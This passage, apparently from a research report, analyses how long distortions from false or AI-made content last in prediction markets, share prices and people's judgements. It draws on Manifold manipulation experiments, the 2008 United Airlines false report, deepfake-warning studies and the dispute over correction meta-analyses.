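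Random assignment provides an undistorted baseline, which the market on Karen Bass lacked. Without the bets, prices in the "yes" and "no" groups would have moved alike on average, so the gap between them measures the distortion.

| Time after the bet | Gap between the groups, in points | Retained share |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 10 | 1 |
| 1 week | 7.5 | 0.75 |
| 30 days | 6.9 | 0.69 |
| 60 days | 5.6 | 0.56 |

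The last figure is the least certain, because real news had moved many prices by then. Its margin of error runs from about 3 to 8 points, so even the low end is well above zero. The figure includes 46 markets that had already settled, where old bets could no longer matter. Without them, the gap was 5.9 points.

Earlier experiments found much faster recovery. Camerer's cancelled racetrack bets left no trace after about 20 minutes, and the effect of Rhode and Strumpf's purchases on the Iowa market wore off within about a day. Rasooly and Rozzi suggest that racetrack odds recovered quickly because bettors see similar races repeatedly and so broadly agree on what the odds should be. The Iowa market concerned a presidential election, so every trader could read polls. Traders on a typical Manifold question had neither similar past questions nor polls to guide them.

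### What a trader earns by correcting the price

Manifold's prices come from a program that holds a reserve of "yes" shares and a reserve of "no" shares. If it holds $y$ of one and $n$ of the other, the price of a "yes" share is $n/(n+y)$. Under the *constant-product rule*, the program must keep $y \times n$ the same after every trade. Someone who spends $x$ units of currency on "yes" shares therefore receives the quantity $q$ that satisfies

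$$(y + x - q)(n + x) = yn$$

Suppose the program holds reserves of 1,000 "yes" shares and 1,000 "no" shares, so the price of "yes" is 0.50. A manipulator spends 105.5 units. The program converts each unit into one "yes" share and one "no" share, since exactly one of the pair will pay 1 unit, and both reserves rise to 1,105.5. It then gives the manipulator "yes" shares until the product of the two reserves is 1,000,000 again, which leaves 904.6 "yes" shares in reserve. The manipulator now has 201 "yes" shares, and the price is 1,105.5 / (1,105.5 + 904.6), or 0.55.

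He paid about 0.525 for each share. If 50% was the right estimate, the shares are worth 100.5 units on average, about 5 less than he paid. A trader who knows this can spend 95.5 units on 201 "no" shares, which returns the price to 0.50 and gives her an expected gain of 5 units. At Manifold's rate, that is five cents for charity. Few people would research a question for five cents, and anyone who did would have to leave 95 units in the market until it closed.

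### The weight traders give to the price

A small reward explains why nobody bothers to correct a price. Traders may also leave it alone because they think it is right. In the model that Rasooly and Rozzi built, each trader has a private estimate $\pi$ and moves it some way towards the market price $p$:

$$\pi' = \lambda p + (1-\lambda)\pi$$

The *learning rate* $\lambda$ is the weight she gives to the price. She buys "no" shares when her revised estimate is below the price, and the size of her bet depends on the gap between them:

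$$p - \pi' = (1-\lambda)(p - \pi)$$

If a trader's private estimate is 40% and a manipulator raises the price from 0.50 to 0.55, her response depends on how much weight she gives the price. If she ignores it, the gap between her estimate and the price widens from 10 points to 15, and she bets more against the price. If she gives it half the weight, the gap widens only from 5 points to 7.5. If she gives it full weight ($\lambda = 1$), her estimate follows the price, so the gap is zero before and after the shock and she has no reason to trade. When every trader does this, nobody pushes the price back, and the whole distortion stays until outside news arrives.

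The two economists ran this model 10,000 times for each set of assumptions, starting with eleven traders whose private estimates were spread evenly from 0 to 100%. Even with $\lambda$ at zero, the price recovered only 40% of the shock, because the traders disliked risk and had little money. Recovery fell to 33% when $\lambda$ was 0.4, to 16% when it was 0.8 and to nothing at 1. With 61 traders, recovery rose to 82%. It also rose, to 52%, when eleven traders all started from the same estimate.

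### Which markets recovered faster

The field data broadly fit the model. The table shows how much of the shock had disappeared after one week in markets with different features.

| Feature | Reversion where it was present or above the median | Reversion elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Number of traders | 33% | 17% |
| Total trading volume | 31% | 19% |
| Volume in the previous 24 hours | 51% | 19% |
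| Same question on Metaculus | 47% | 23% |

Metaculus is a separate forecasting site, so its presence gave traders an estimate that the bets had not affected. The comparisons are suggestive, but only the difference for recent volume was significant at the usual 5% level, and busy markets may differ from quiet ones in other ways. No group recovered fully. The quarter of markets with the most traders, 56 on average, retained 63% of the shock after a week.

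Polls give election traders an outside estimate to check the price against, as Metaculus did for traders on Manifold. Unlike a false trade, a fake poll distorts that estimate, so it could weaken the correction as well as move the price.

These results come from markets in Manifold's play currency, Mana, and might not hold when real money is at stake. In September 2024 the platform announced markets in a second currency, Sweepcash, which users could redeem for about a dollar each, and Rasooly and Rozzi repeated the experiment on 110 of them. They moved prices up or down by 4 points, partly because news of their study was circulating and a run of identical 5-point jumps might have given them away. The 8-point gap between the markets moved up and those moved down fell to 5.9 points after one day and 4.6 after six, a retained share of 0.58. The gap closed faster than in the first experiment,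 but at about the same rate as in the Mana markets that had traded in the previous day. Recent trading therefore seems to have mattered more than real money.

Traders still had very little to gain from correcting prices. The average bet was $15.72. If the price began near 50 cents, a trader who reversed the price change from a bet of that size could expect to gain about 60 cents, and she would have paid slightly more than that in Manifold's 5% withdrawal fee.

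It is unclear how far the findings apply to a market worth millions. Rasooly and Rozzi expect a shock of a given size to last longer there, because reversing it would take more money and traders might read a costly bet as a sign of inside knowledge. Kalshi's claim that a million-dollar bet moved its odds for only nine seconds suggests the opposite. Large markets also have professional traders watching them constantly, whereas nobody may look at a quiet Manifold market for days.

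### A trader who keeps pushing

The Manifold bets were single pushes. A rich trader with a fixed opinion can go on buying, and *Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, by Bridget Smart and three colleagues, simulates such a "whale" alongside 100 well-informed traders. In a simplified version of their model, each side's buying pressure is proportional to its money multiplied by the difference between its valuation and the price. The price settles where the two pressures cancel:

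$$m - \eta = \rho\,(W - \eta)$$

Here $m$ is the price, $\eta$ the true value, $W$ the whale's valuation and $\rho$ the whale's share of the money in the market. If a contract is worth 50 cents and a whale with 30% of the money values it at 80, the price settles at 59 cents.

In the simulations, the whale overvalued the contract by 10 points and needed about 40% of the money to cause a meaningful error. Few people could command that share of a presidential market, though in a thin market it might take only a few thousand dollars. As in the Manifold model, the simulated traders could copy the market price to varying degrees. Small or moderate copying barely changed how fast the price recovered. When all traders relied on the price alone, the error faded more slowly and the price swung back and forth.

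The formula can also describe a fake poll if $\rho$ is the share of money held by traders who believe it. Bass's price on Kalshi rose by 2.9 cents. Believers who thought her chances had improved by 10 points would need to hold 29% of the money to produce that rise. If a retraction then convinced traders holding half of the believers' money, the rise would shrink to about 1.5 cents. In this simple model, the share of the distortion that remains equals the share of the misled traders' money held by those who have not seen or accepted the correction. The model assumes that everyone keeps trading, which is doubtful in a market as thin as that one.

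### The United Airlines report of 2008

The best-documented false report about a share price is much older than generative AI, and nobody seems to have planned it. Carvalho, Klagge and Moench (2009) reconstructed it minute by minute in *The Persistent Effects of a False News Shock*. On Sunday 7 September 2008, a 2002 *Chicago Tribune* article about the bankruptcy of United Airlines' parent company appeared, undated, among the most viewed stories on a Florida newspaper's website. Google's news software indexed it, and the next morning an employee of a financial information company found it in a search and mistook it for new.

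| Time on 8 September | What happened | Share price |
|---|---|---|
| 10:53 | The employee posts a summary to Bloomberg's service | $11.85 |
| 11:00 | The price reaches its low | $3.00 |
| 11:07 | The NASDAQ exchange halts trading | about $8 |
| 11:16 | Bloomberg reports United's denial | halted |
| 12:30 | Trading resumes | about $11.25 |
| Close | | $10.92 |

At its lowest, the price was 76% below the previous close of $12.30. It had recovered more than half of the loss when the exchange halted trading, nine minutes before Bloomberg reported the denial. Some buyers must have doubted the story or thought $3 was too cheap. The article mentioned a share price of 97 cents, which would have alerted careful readers. This partial recovery fits the view that traders seeking profit correct prices.

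When trading resumed, anyone could know that the report was six years old, and the price had recovered all but 60 cents of its fall. It then slipped again and closed 11.2% below the previous close, although about a third of that drop came before the summary went out. On 11 September it fell as low as $9.12.

To find out how much of this the false report caused, Carvalho and colleagues estimated a *counterfactual*, the path the price would probably have taken without it. They used six months of earlier data to relate United's return in each 15-minute period to the returns on the S&P 500 index of large American companies, an index of airline shares, and crude oil. For example, if the estimates implied that United usually falls by 1.5% when the S&P 500 falls by 1% and the other two don't change, a 1% fall in the S&P 500 would lower the counterfactual price by 1.5%. Starting from the last price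 before the episode, they added up the movements that the three factors implied for each later period.

The actual price stayed more than two standard errors below the model's counterfactual until the end of the third session. Over the four days after the report, it averaged 19% below the counterfactual, and the gap reached 25%. The gap did not close until 16 September, the seventh session. From then until 24 September the average difference was 0.3%, which suggests that the model was a good guide to the price.

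The initial fall was about 76%, so an average gap of 19% means that about a quarter of it remained. At the close on the first day, measured against the price just before the report spread, about a tenth had remained. The distortion therefore seems to have grown after the correction. But if other bad news about United came out that week, the model's estimate of the false report's effect would wrongly include the effect of that news, and a single episode isn't enough to rule that out.

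The three economists looked for explanations but found none that worked. If buyers had stayed away because the shares had become hard to trade, the gap between buying and selling prices should have widened and volume should have dropped, but on the following days the gap was close to normal and volume was, if anything, high. If investors had become unsure which news about United to believe, the price should have become more volatile than the factors implied, but it did not. The investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed on 15 September, and both it and United had ties to the bank JPMorgan Chase, but adding a measure of American banks' health to the model barely changed the result. The economists left the question open in a later summary, *How Well Do Financial Markets Separate News from Noise?* (2011).

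Risk may partly explain why traders closed the 19% gap slowly, but not why it widened. Even after adjusting for moves in the market, other airlines and oil, United's share price typically moved by about 6% a day. An investor who bought the shares to profit from the gap could easily have lost money before it closed, especially in a week of financial panic.

The report also hurt companies it did not mention. Shares in American, Continental, Delta and US Airways fell 26% to 32% at their lowest and closed down 2.5% to 5.3%. Investors presumably took a bankruptcy at United as a sign of trouble for the whole industry. Using a similar model for each company, Carvalho and colleagues found that the effects were smaller than at United but about as persistent.

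*Sell the rumour, buy the fact?* (Marshall, Visaltanachoti and Cooper, 2014) gives a more optimistic account, in which other airlines and suppliers rebounded and the harm to United's shares lasted four days. Unlike the other study, it compared prices with their level before the rumour and used broad industry indices instead of individual airlines. The share of a distortion that remains depends heavily on which price level is treated as undistorted, even when everyone agrees on what happened.

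### Real news can reverse too

A price's return to its earlier level does not by itself show that traders have detected a falsehood. In *Political Shocks and Price Discovery in Prediction Markets*, Tsang and Yang (2026) studied more than 3.6 million Polymarket trades from the 2024 presidential election. They tracked the price of a contract on Donald Trump from just before each of three real events to four hours after.

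| Event | Price before, in cents | Furthest point | Four hours later | Share of the move that remained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biden–Trump debate | 61 | 72 | 63 | 0.18 |
| Attempt to assassinate Trump | 60 | 71 | 71 | 1.00 |
| Biden's withdrawal | 66 | 62 | 64 | 0.50 |

All three reports were true, yet most of the rise after the debate disappeared. The proposed explanation is that buying raises a price in two ways. Some of the effect is permanent, because traders treat purchases as information. The rest is temporary, because a burst of buying uses up the available offers, and the price falls back when sellers make new ones. Tsang and Yang separate the two by relating price changes both to net buying in each five-minute interval and to the change in net buying since the previous interval. If net buying goes from 0 to 10 and back to 0, the effects of the two changes (+10 and −10) cancel,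 but the effect of the 10 itself remains.

The temporary part was relatively large after the debate, while the permanent part dominated after the assassination attempt. Biden's withdrawal produced heavy trading in both directions, probably because traders read the same news differently, but the price moved little overall.

Some of the shift from a fake would therefore vanish within hours even if nobody discovered the fake. A price that holds its new level for four hours may reflect real news or a fake that nobody has exposed yet, and the price record alone isn't enough to tell which.

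*When are prediction market prices most informative?* (2018) examines 952,141 trades on the exchange Intrade between 2008 and 2012, around the release of real Gallup polls at one o'clock. Inexperienced traders responded first, and they seemed to react more to the release of a poll than to its content. More experienced traders arrived in the second hour and corrected some of the mispricing. Prices were least accurate in the first hour after the release, but they had been nearly as inaccurate in the two hours before it, so the poll can't account for most of the inaccuracy. If traders react to a fake poll in the same way, it would affect prices most in the first hour, before the traders best able to spot it arrive.

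### AI-made images and false stories

On 22 May 2023, a fake photograph of an explosion near the Pentagon spread on Twitter. Bloomberg Law's *Fake AI Photo of Pentagon Blast Went Viral, Tripped Stocks* (2023) called it possibly the first AI-generated image to move the market. The S&P 500 fell about 0.3% just after 10 a.m. and rebounded quickly once news emerged that the picture was a hoax. The Deccan Herald reported that the dip lasted ten minutes.

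The local fire department posted a denial of the explosion just before 10:30. According to Tom Kertscher of the fact-checking site PolitiFact, the authorities had debunked the report within 20 minutes. If the dip began just after ten and lasted ten minutes, the index had recovered before the fire department's post. Traders may have relied on earlier doubts about the picture, or noticed that no news organisation was confirming an explosion at such a closely watched building. The rebound at United Airlines also began before the denial.

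A 0.3% move could happen on any morning. The fact-checking site Snopes said only that the image may have caused the dip, noting a fall of 0.26% in the four minutes after one prominent account posted it. Snopes was also cautious about whether AI had made the image. Patrick O'Hare, an analyst quoted in the Deccan Herald, thought trading programs had picked up the story but that the fall was too small for news that bad. If he was right, most traders never believed the story, and the episode is weak evidence of how long a distortion lasts when people do believe it.

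The dip was brief, but Fortune (2023) pointed out that anyone who had planned the hoax would have had plenty of time to profit. It also reported that a Deutsche Bank strategist expected the problem to grow as the images became more convincing.

Reports of more recent AI cases give more detail on motives than on prices. Tech Times UK's *Man Used ChatGPT to Fake £154 Million Oil Company Takeover* (November 2026) reported that Christopher Woolcott had admitted creating fake financial documents and identities, with guidance from ChatGPT, to promote a bogus bid for the oil company Touchstone Exploration. He owned shares worth nearly £70,000 and hoped to double their value.

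In May 2026, a man in China's Sichuan province used an AI model to write a stock market article of about 3,000 characters that included made-up changes to stamp duty and trading rules. He did it to earn money from web traffic, according to *网民滥用AI编造股市谣言被处罚* (2026), a report on his penalty by the Chinese news site 内蒙古新闻网. The authorities accused him of disrupting the market, but the report doesn't mention any price movement. Someone paid by the click can earn money without moving prices, so he has no reason to stop when traders ignore him.

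No measured AI case yet combines a clear initial shift, a dated correction and a reliable counterfactual. Even the Median poll, the best-recorded AI-assisted case of 2026, lacks a final price. Columnists have offered psychological explanations instead. The Irish Times' *Fake news* (2026) suggests that investors may keep acting as if a story were true when they know it is false, and that deepfakes make the problem worse. United's slow recovery is consistent with this, but also with other explanations, and the price alone cannot show what investors believed.

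### Why a small error can outlast a large one

Arithmetic partly explains why the Manifold shocks lasted months and the Pentagon dip lasted minutes. With both reserves at 1,000 and a true probability of 50%, the constant-product rule gives the following rewards for returning the price to 0.50.

| False price | Cost of returning it to 0.50, in units | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 95 | 5 |
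| 0.60 | 184 | 21 |
| 0.80 | 500 | 250 |

Traders can gain fifty times as much by correcting an error six times as large. Checking a claim takes roughly the same effort whatever the size of the error, so people will investigate a 30-point jump and ignore a 5-point one. Other exchanges use different rules, but the reward generally grows faster than the error, because traders correcting a bigger error make more profit on each share and can trade more shares before the price is right.

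The lasting effect of a price change also depends on how plausible it is. A contract that goes from 50 to 55 cents might reflect a private poll or a well-informed bettor, so traders sensibly move their own estimates a little. If it goes from 50 to 95 without any news, most would suspect a mistake or an attack. Rasooly and Rozzi therefore expect medium-sized shocks to have the greatest lasting effect, though they tested only shocks of 4 and 5 points.

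A public correction weakens both protections. Traders no longer have to do the checking themselves, and they learn that the recent movement contained no information, which in the model amounts to lowering the learning rate for that movement. The Manifold traders got no correction. They saw a slightly higher price and could not know that two economists had produced it at random.

United's shares seem to have gone through both stages. The $3 price was absurd to anyone who checked, and it lasted minutes. A discount of 10% to 25% remained, but the airline had recently reported a loss and was operating in a financial crisis, so investors could easily have found reasons for the discount that had nothing to do with the old article. Even a large falsehood that has been fully exposed can therefore leave behind a small, plausible error.

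If this reasoning is right, modest AI fakes will distort prices longest. A poll that gives the favourite a few extra points moves the odds slightly, so people have little to gain from exposing it and no reason to look. Wedgewood's polls circulated for about four months before a tip led someone to expose them. Rasooly and Rozzi think their results understate the danger, because a real manipulator could bet repeatedly and vary the amounts. They also suggest that well-chosen comments on a market's page might shift its price without any bet, which they did not test. Language models would produce such comments for very little money.

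## Do people's judgements return once they know the content was false?

Unlike prices, beliefs aren't recorded as they change, so researchers have to ask people about them. They usually do this in experiments that show people a falsehood, correct it and then question them. Several meta-analyses have averaged the results of many such experiments, but most of this research doesn't involve AI. A few newer experiments use AI-made videos and articles, mostly about accusations and arguments rather than polls or prices.

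### Three comparisons

Studies measure beliefs on different scales, so meta-analysts convert each result into a *standardised effect size*. The most common is $d$, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation.

Suppose people rate a mayor's honesty out of 100, with a standard deviation of 20. The average rating is 66 among people who have read nothing about her, 50 among those who have read a false accusation, and 60 among those who have read the accusation and then a correction.

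| Groups compared | Difference in points | $d$ | Name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accusation only, and nothing | 16 | 0.8 | Misinformation effect |
| Accusation only, and accusation with correction | 10 | 0.5 | Correction effect |
| Accusation with correction, and nothing | 6 | 0.3 | Persistence effect |

A $d$ of 0.5 means the average person who read the correction rates the mayor higher than about 69% of those who read only the accusation do. In a single experiment, the correction and persistence effects add up to the misinformation effect. The retained share is the persistence effect divided by the misinformation effect, here 0.3/0.8, or about 0.38. A large correction effect can therefore occur alongside a large persistence effect if the falsehood had a strong influence initially.

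Chan, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Debunking*, pooled 52 effects from experiments with 6,878 people and found that judgements only partly recovered after correction. The misinformation effects averaged between 2.41 and 3.08, which is very large for psychology. Corrections had an effect of 1.14 to 1.33, and a persistence effect of 0.75 to 1.06 remained. The three ranges don't quite add up as they would in one experiment, but they suggest that roughly a quarter to a half of the original effect survived. More of it survived when people had thought up reasons to support the falsehood before learning that it was false.

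Walter and Tukachinsky (2019), in *A meta-analytic examination of the continued influence of misinformation*, found a much smaller effect across 32 studies with 6,527 people. The correlation between having read a corrected falsehood and holding accurate views was −0.05, which is only just statistically significant and equivalent to a $d$ of about 0.1 for groups of equal size. Both teams conclude that some influence survives correction, but the other team's estimate is seven to ten times as large, probably because the two teams pooled different experiments and measured reliance differently.

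Walter and Tukachinsky found that corrections worked better when they came from the source of the falsehood, which counts in favour of Median's retraction. Corrections worked less well when people had seen the falsehood several times, when it came from a credible source, and when time had passed before the correction. Bass's poll had spread through several news outlets over four days. In the warehouse experiment, a later correction worked as well as an immediate one, but the delay was only a few minutes of reading.

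An earlier meta-analysis of 65 studies, *How to unring the bell* (Walter and Murphy, 2018), suggests that laboratory results may not carry over at full strength. Corrections had a correlation of 0.48 with belief when researchers had invented the false claim, but only 0.14 when the claim came from the real world. In political studies the figure was 0.15. People who have just read an invented story have no other reason to believe it, but they may have held a false belief about real politics for years. A fake poll falls between the two, since its figures are new to the reader but the candidates are not.

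### Did corrections of false science fail?

In June 2023 Man-pui Sally Chan and Dolores Albarracín, who both worked on the 2017 meta-analysis, published another on false claims about science, such as those about vaccines. They reported that attempts to debunk these claims were "on average, not successful". Other researchers soon cited the paper as evidence that corrections do little.

The average was close to zero because of what went into it. Some experiments compare corrected people with misled people and so measure the correction effect. Others compare corrected people with people who never saw the falsehood, which gives the persistence effect. Chan and Albarracín put a minus sign in front of every persistence effect and averaged the two kinds together. For the mayor, that would mean averaging +0.5 and −0.3 to get 0.1, although the correction undid more than half of the damage. If $D$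 is the misinformation effect, $R$ the retained share, and both kinds of effect are equally common, the average is

$$\frac{(1-R)D - RD}{2} = \frac{D(1-2R)}{2}$$

This is zero when $R$ is one half, however large $D$ is, so an average near zero means that corrections removed about half of the falsehood's influence.

Butler, DeGutis and colleagues (2025) made this objection in *Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, published in the same journal as the meta-analysis. Simmons (2025) illustrated it in *Meaningless Means #4* with a dieter who wants to lose ten pounds and loses five. It would be a mistake to average the five pounds lost with the five not lost and conclude that the diet had no effect.

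The figures in circulation differ, partly because Chan and Albarracín found mistakes in how they had coded some effect sizes and corrected the article.

| What the figure measures | $d$ | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Combined average, as first published (205 effects) | 0.19 | −0.06 to 0.43 |
| Combined average, corrected (245 effects) | 0.11 | −0.04 to 0.26 |
| Correction effect alone, by Chan and Albarracín | 0.39 | 0.28 to 0.50 |
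| Correction effect alone, by Simmons | 0.48 | not given |
| Persistence effect alone, by Simmons | 0.39 | not given |

The older average still appears in the preprint abstract of *Corrections are Effective for Science Misinformation*. The two correction effects come from the same data, but Simmons's model allows effects from the same study to be related, while the other model treats them as independent.

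In *Reply to: Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, Chan and Albarracín (2025) defend combining correction and persistence effects on practical grounds. Only 28% of the experiments measured both, so using one kind alone would have meant discarding many studies. They also found signs of selective publication in both groups. Without it, the results of small studies should scatter evenly around the average when plotted against their precision, but weak correction effects were missing from one plot and weak persistence effects from the other. Researchers who study corrections may seldom publish failed corrections, and those who study persistence may seldom publish cases where nothing persisted. Combining the two kinds gave a more even plot, but two opposite biases can balance without making the average a good measure of whether corrections work.

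The critics used the numbers that Chan and Albarracín had posted, so very little of this dispute is about data. Correcting the coding mistakes left the combined average close to zero and statistically insignificant. Hu, Lu and Yang (2025), in *Replication of Chan and Albarracín (2023)*, reran the analysis and confirmed its main results, though they found discrepancies in some further checks. Their rerun started from the numbers as coded, so it cannot show whether the coding was right.

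The main disagreement is about what counts as successful debunking. Chan and Albarracín use "debunking" for "falsifying a misconception rather than simply reducing belief in it", so by their standard a correction that leaves half the influence in place has not succeeded. Most readers would take "not successful" to mean that people went on believing as before. The two sides also disagree about how many citing papers presented the work as evidence that corrections are ineffective. Butler and colleagues counted 18 of 52, while Chan and Albarracín counted six, one of which Albarracín had co-written.

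Simmons's figures imply a retained share of 0.39/(0.39 + 0.48), or about 0.45. He warns against citing any of these averages because the studies differ so much and some of the effect sizes may be invalid. The same caution applies to this share, though it falls within the range implied by the 2017 meta-analysis. The two camps also agree more than their exchange suggests. Two weeks later, Albarracín and Briony Swire-Thompson, one of Butler's co-authors, both signed an American Psychological Association consensus statement, *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation* (van der Linden, Albarracín and colleagues, 2025). It states that debunking generally reduces misperceptions without eliminating them.

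### Viewers who knew the confession was fake

The meta-analyses mostly cover written falsehoods. AI can now make a convincing video of someone confessing to a crime, and platforms and lawmakers have relied heavily on labels to limit the harm. Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, tested whether a label is enough. They made their own videos, so no participant could have seen them before.

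The first two experiments used a video of John Carter, an invented local official, admitting in a bar that he took a bribe. The deepfake put one actor's face on another's performance. A control group saw the real recording with slot-machine noise over the incriminating words. Some viewers read beforehand that the video had been "identified and flagged as a deepfake". Everyone then rated Carter's guilt from −3 ("definitely not") to 3 ("definitely yes"), with 0 labelled "impossible to say".

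In the first experiment, with 175 people, viewers who had read the warning gave an average rating of 0.87, against −0.40 in the control group. Just over half of the warned viewers called him guilty and cited the video. The second experiment, with 275 people, also included viewers who saw the deepfake without a warning, so a retained share can be calculated.

| What people saw | Average guilt rating | Retained share |
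|---|---|---|
| Confession drowned out by noise | −0.29 | 0 (baseline) |
| Deepfake, no warning | 2.14 | 1 |
| Deepfake, after a general warning that deepfakes exist | 0.73 | 0.42 |
| Deepfake, after a warning that this video was one | 0.62 | 0.37 |

The general warning worked almost as well as the specific one, although it did not make people more likely to think the video was fake. It seems to have made them less sure of what they saw, whether the video was real or fake. This is a drawback when the evidence is true. Viewers of the genuine recording rated Carter's guilt at 2.18 without a warning and 1.49 after the general one.

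A third experiment with 223 people used a fully AI-generated video of a vegan influencer who admits to eating a burger. From the video, 88% of unwarned viewers and 56% of warned viewers concluded that she had eaten it. The experiment had no control group without a confession, so it is unknown how much of the full effect remained among warned viewers.

In all three experiments the warning came before the video, so nobody believed the confession and then learned it was fake, the way readers of the Median poll believed it and then learned it was false. The experiments show how far people can discount something they already know is fake, but they don't test a later correction. A correction could work better or worse than a warning. People who have been warned can watch sceptically, but Walter and Murphy found that rebuttals after a falsehood worked better than warnings before it, with correlations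 of 0.38 and 0.16.

Some of the remaining influence may be reasonable. Clark and Lewandowsky found that viewers who accepted that the video was fake still rated Carter guiltier than the control group did. In the second experiment their average was 0.43, a retained share of about 0.3. But this group apparently included anyone who thought the video was "maybe" a deepfake, and a viewer who sees a fair chance that the confession is genuine has some reason to rate Carter guiltier.

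The design could also have inflated the result. The researchers excluded people who could not say where Carter had hidden the money, which would have removed viewers who stopped listening because the video was fake. This probably mattered little in the second experiment, which ended up with similar numbers of unwarned (37) and warned (34) viewers of the deepfake. Clark and Lewandowsky also note that some participants may have treated the confession as part of the plot, since the video was fake and both the man and the story were invented.

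Spearing, Norgard and colleagues (2026), in *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*, ran two larger experiments, each with 1,250 people in Britain. Participants read about a hit-and-run crash, and most then watched an AI-generated woman say on a podcast that she had seen a politician at the wheel. A warning that the video was a suspected deepfake lowered viewers' ratings of his guilt, but warned viewers still rated him guiltier than people who had only read about the crash did.

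In the second experiment, the researchers also tried to discredit the supposed witness. A voiceover introduced her as either a respected doctor or a publicity-seeker with fraud convictions. The unflattering introduction reduced the video's influence but did not make the warning more effective. When viewers got both the warning and the unflattering introduction, the video still had about half the influence it had on unwarned viewers who were told she was a respected doctor.

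### When the correction comes afterwards

The closest match to a retracted AI fake is a study of text. *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* (Spearing, Gile and colleagues, 2025) used articles that ChatGPT wrote in favour of trickle-down economics, the idea that tax cuts for the rich benefit everyone. The article in the second experiment, with 620 Americans, included invented experts and statistics. Some participants then read a 77-word correction, which described the evidence as largely incorrect and summarised the criticisms of the theory. Others read a passage before the article about how AI tools can invent facts, and some read both the passage and the correction. After a one-minute word puzzle, everyone rated seven statements about the economy.

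The correction had an effect of 0.36. A retained share follows from the published test statistics, because when groups are of about equal size, the statistic $F$ for the difference between two of them is proportional to the square of that difference. For misled readers against the control group $F$ was 37.51, and for corrected readers against the control group it was 12.05:

$$R = \sqrt{\frac{12.05}{37.51}} \approx 0.57$$

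So more than half of the article's influence survived the correction. The same calculation gives about 0.70 for readers who had only the advance passage, though they did not differ reliably from readers who had no help. For readers who had both the passage and the correction, it gives 0.24, which the experiment could not distinguish from zero. A disclaimer like the one ChatGPT displays, which participants in the first experiment read after the article, had no detectable effect.

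These shares may be a little high for factual claims. The statements were about economic policy, so a reader who learned that the experts were invented could still find the general argument attractive. The correction also did not answer every false claim in the article.

In both experiments, the article had the same influence whether the byline named ChatGPT or a human author. This only partly supports applying older findings to AI-made text, because ChatGPT wrote the article under both bylines.

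Manipulated videos of real politicians produced a different pattern. Hameleers, van der Meer and colleagues tested them in 2021 on more than 3,000 adults in the United States and the Netherlands (*Radical Right-Wing Political Deepfakes Can Successfully Delegitimize Targeted Political Actors*, 2026). Americans saw a manipulated video of Nancy Pelosi apparently sympathising with the Capitol rioters. Dutch participants saw one of Sybrand Buma, a moderate Christian Democrat, giving an extreme anti-immigrant speech. Some participants then read a fact-check that refuted the statements point by point.

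Petrova (2026) reports in *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake* that most viewers found the videos hard to believe even without a fact-check. The fact-check made the videos even less believable but did not improve the politicians' ratings, which had fallen most among their own supporters. This fits Thorson's idea that a bad impression can outlast the belief behind it. The low initial belief in the videos also helps explain why the fact-check did not improve ratings, since few viewers held the belief it corrected.

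Participants answered questions at the start, after two days and again three days later, though, and by the last round the politicians' ratings had largely recovered, even without a successful correction. Americans who saw the video twice rated Pelosi even lower, so recovery might be slower for a clip that keeps circulating. The videos were also crude by current standards, with visible glitches and voice actors instead of cloned voices.

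### Retracted stories about a person

Deepfake viewers judged guilt in a particular incident, but a retraction often works better when people are forming a general impression of someone. Mickelberg, Walker and colleagues (2025), in *Did he or didn't he?*, ran three experiments with about 300 people each. Participants read 27 short statements about a man called John, most of them dull. One made him look bad, and some participants later read a message retracting it. A comparison group read a neutral statement in its place. Everyone then rated John's likeability on a seven-point scale.

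| False statement about John | Fall in likability without a retraction | Fall after a retraction | Retained share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had an affair with his best friend's wife | 0.74 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| Kicked his dog hard in the head | 1.51 | 0.31 | 0.21 |
| Cut down his neighbours' chestnut tree | 0.69 | −0.08 (a slight rise) | −0.12 |

Mickelberg and colleagues describe the evidence as mixed because only the dog story had a statistically detectable remaining effect. But a fifth of the initial effect remained for both the dog story and the affair story. The dog story's initial effect was twice as large, so the remaining fifth was large enough to detect with a hundred people in each group. Across the three experiments, the average remaining effect was small, and its margin of error included zero. On questions about what John had done, at most 12% of the influence remained.

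In experiments by Cohen and colleagues, refuted accusations against fictional politicians had a larger lingering effect, and still damaged people's opinions of them two days later. Politicians may be harder to clear than a stranger called John because people already suspect politicians of misconduct, so a false accusation fits what they expect.

Spearing, Norgard and colleagues suggest another reason for the differences. A retracted story about a man's character leaves nothing unexplained, so readers can go back to thinking of him as ordinary. But if a witness to a crash turns out to be a deepfake, people still don't know who was driving, and the false accusation is the only answer they have. Spearing and colleagues are applying the gap theory from the warehouse experiments to accusations, but they did not test it directly, which would have meant giving some people another suspect.

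### How long the correction lasts

The experiments with John and the economics article measured beliefs within minutes. A correction could work at first and still fail later, as Horvath and colleagues' fact-check about immigration did.

An article in the *British Journal of Political Science*, using evidence from the 2020 US election, concluded that the effects of fact-checks were still detectable more than two weeks after people read them. *Errata for Conceptual Replication of Four Key Findings about Factual Corrections*, posted on the political scientist Alexander Coppock's website, withdraws that claim because the effect by then was indistinguishable from zero. The finding that effects lasted a week still stands.

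When a correction wears off, its fading increases the distortion only if the falsehood's effect fades more slowly. Suppose an accusation lowers a candidate's rating by 10 points and a correction immediately restores 7. If the accusation loses half its effect every week and the correction loses half every three days, the candidate is 3 points down immediately after the correction, almost 4 points down three days later, and about 1 point down after three weeks. The distortion grows for a few days although nobody has repeated the accusation. If the correction lasted longer than the accusation, the candidate could end up slightly ahead. These numbers are made up, but they show why a test straight after the correction can understate the distortion a few days later, and why the distortion can still shrink over time.

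The deepfakes of Pelosi and Buma lost most of their effect within a week. A fact-check whose effect lasted a week would therefore have been enough, but fact-checking did not change ratings. Few experiments follow both the falsehood and the correction for longer than a week. Election campaigns last for months, and people meet the same claims and corrections repeatedly during that time, but most experiments don't test this repetition.

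### From an accusation to a withdrawn number

None of this evidence comes from a published poll that was later withdrawn, but it adds a reason to expect a bare number to have less lasting influence than an accusation. Most of the influence on Pelosi's ratings seems to have come from a bad feeling about her, which the fact-check did not change. A fake poll lead is unlikely to cause such a feeling.

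The studies where the largest share of the false content's influence remained after correction, such as those using the deepfake accusation and the economics article, also gave people very little other information about the question they had to answer. Voters in a mayoral race usually have more.

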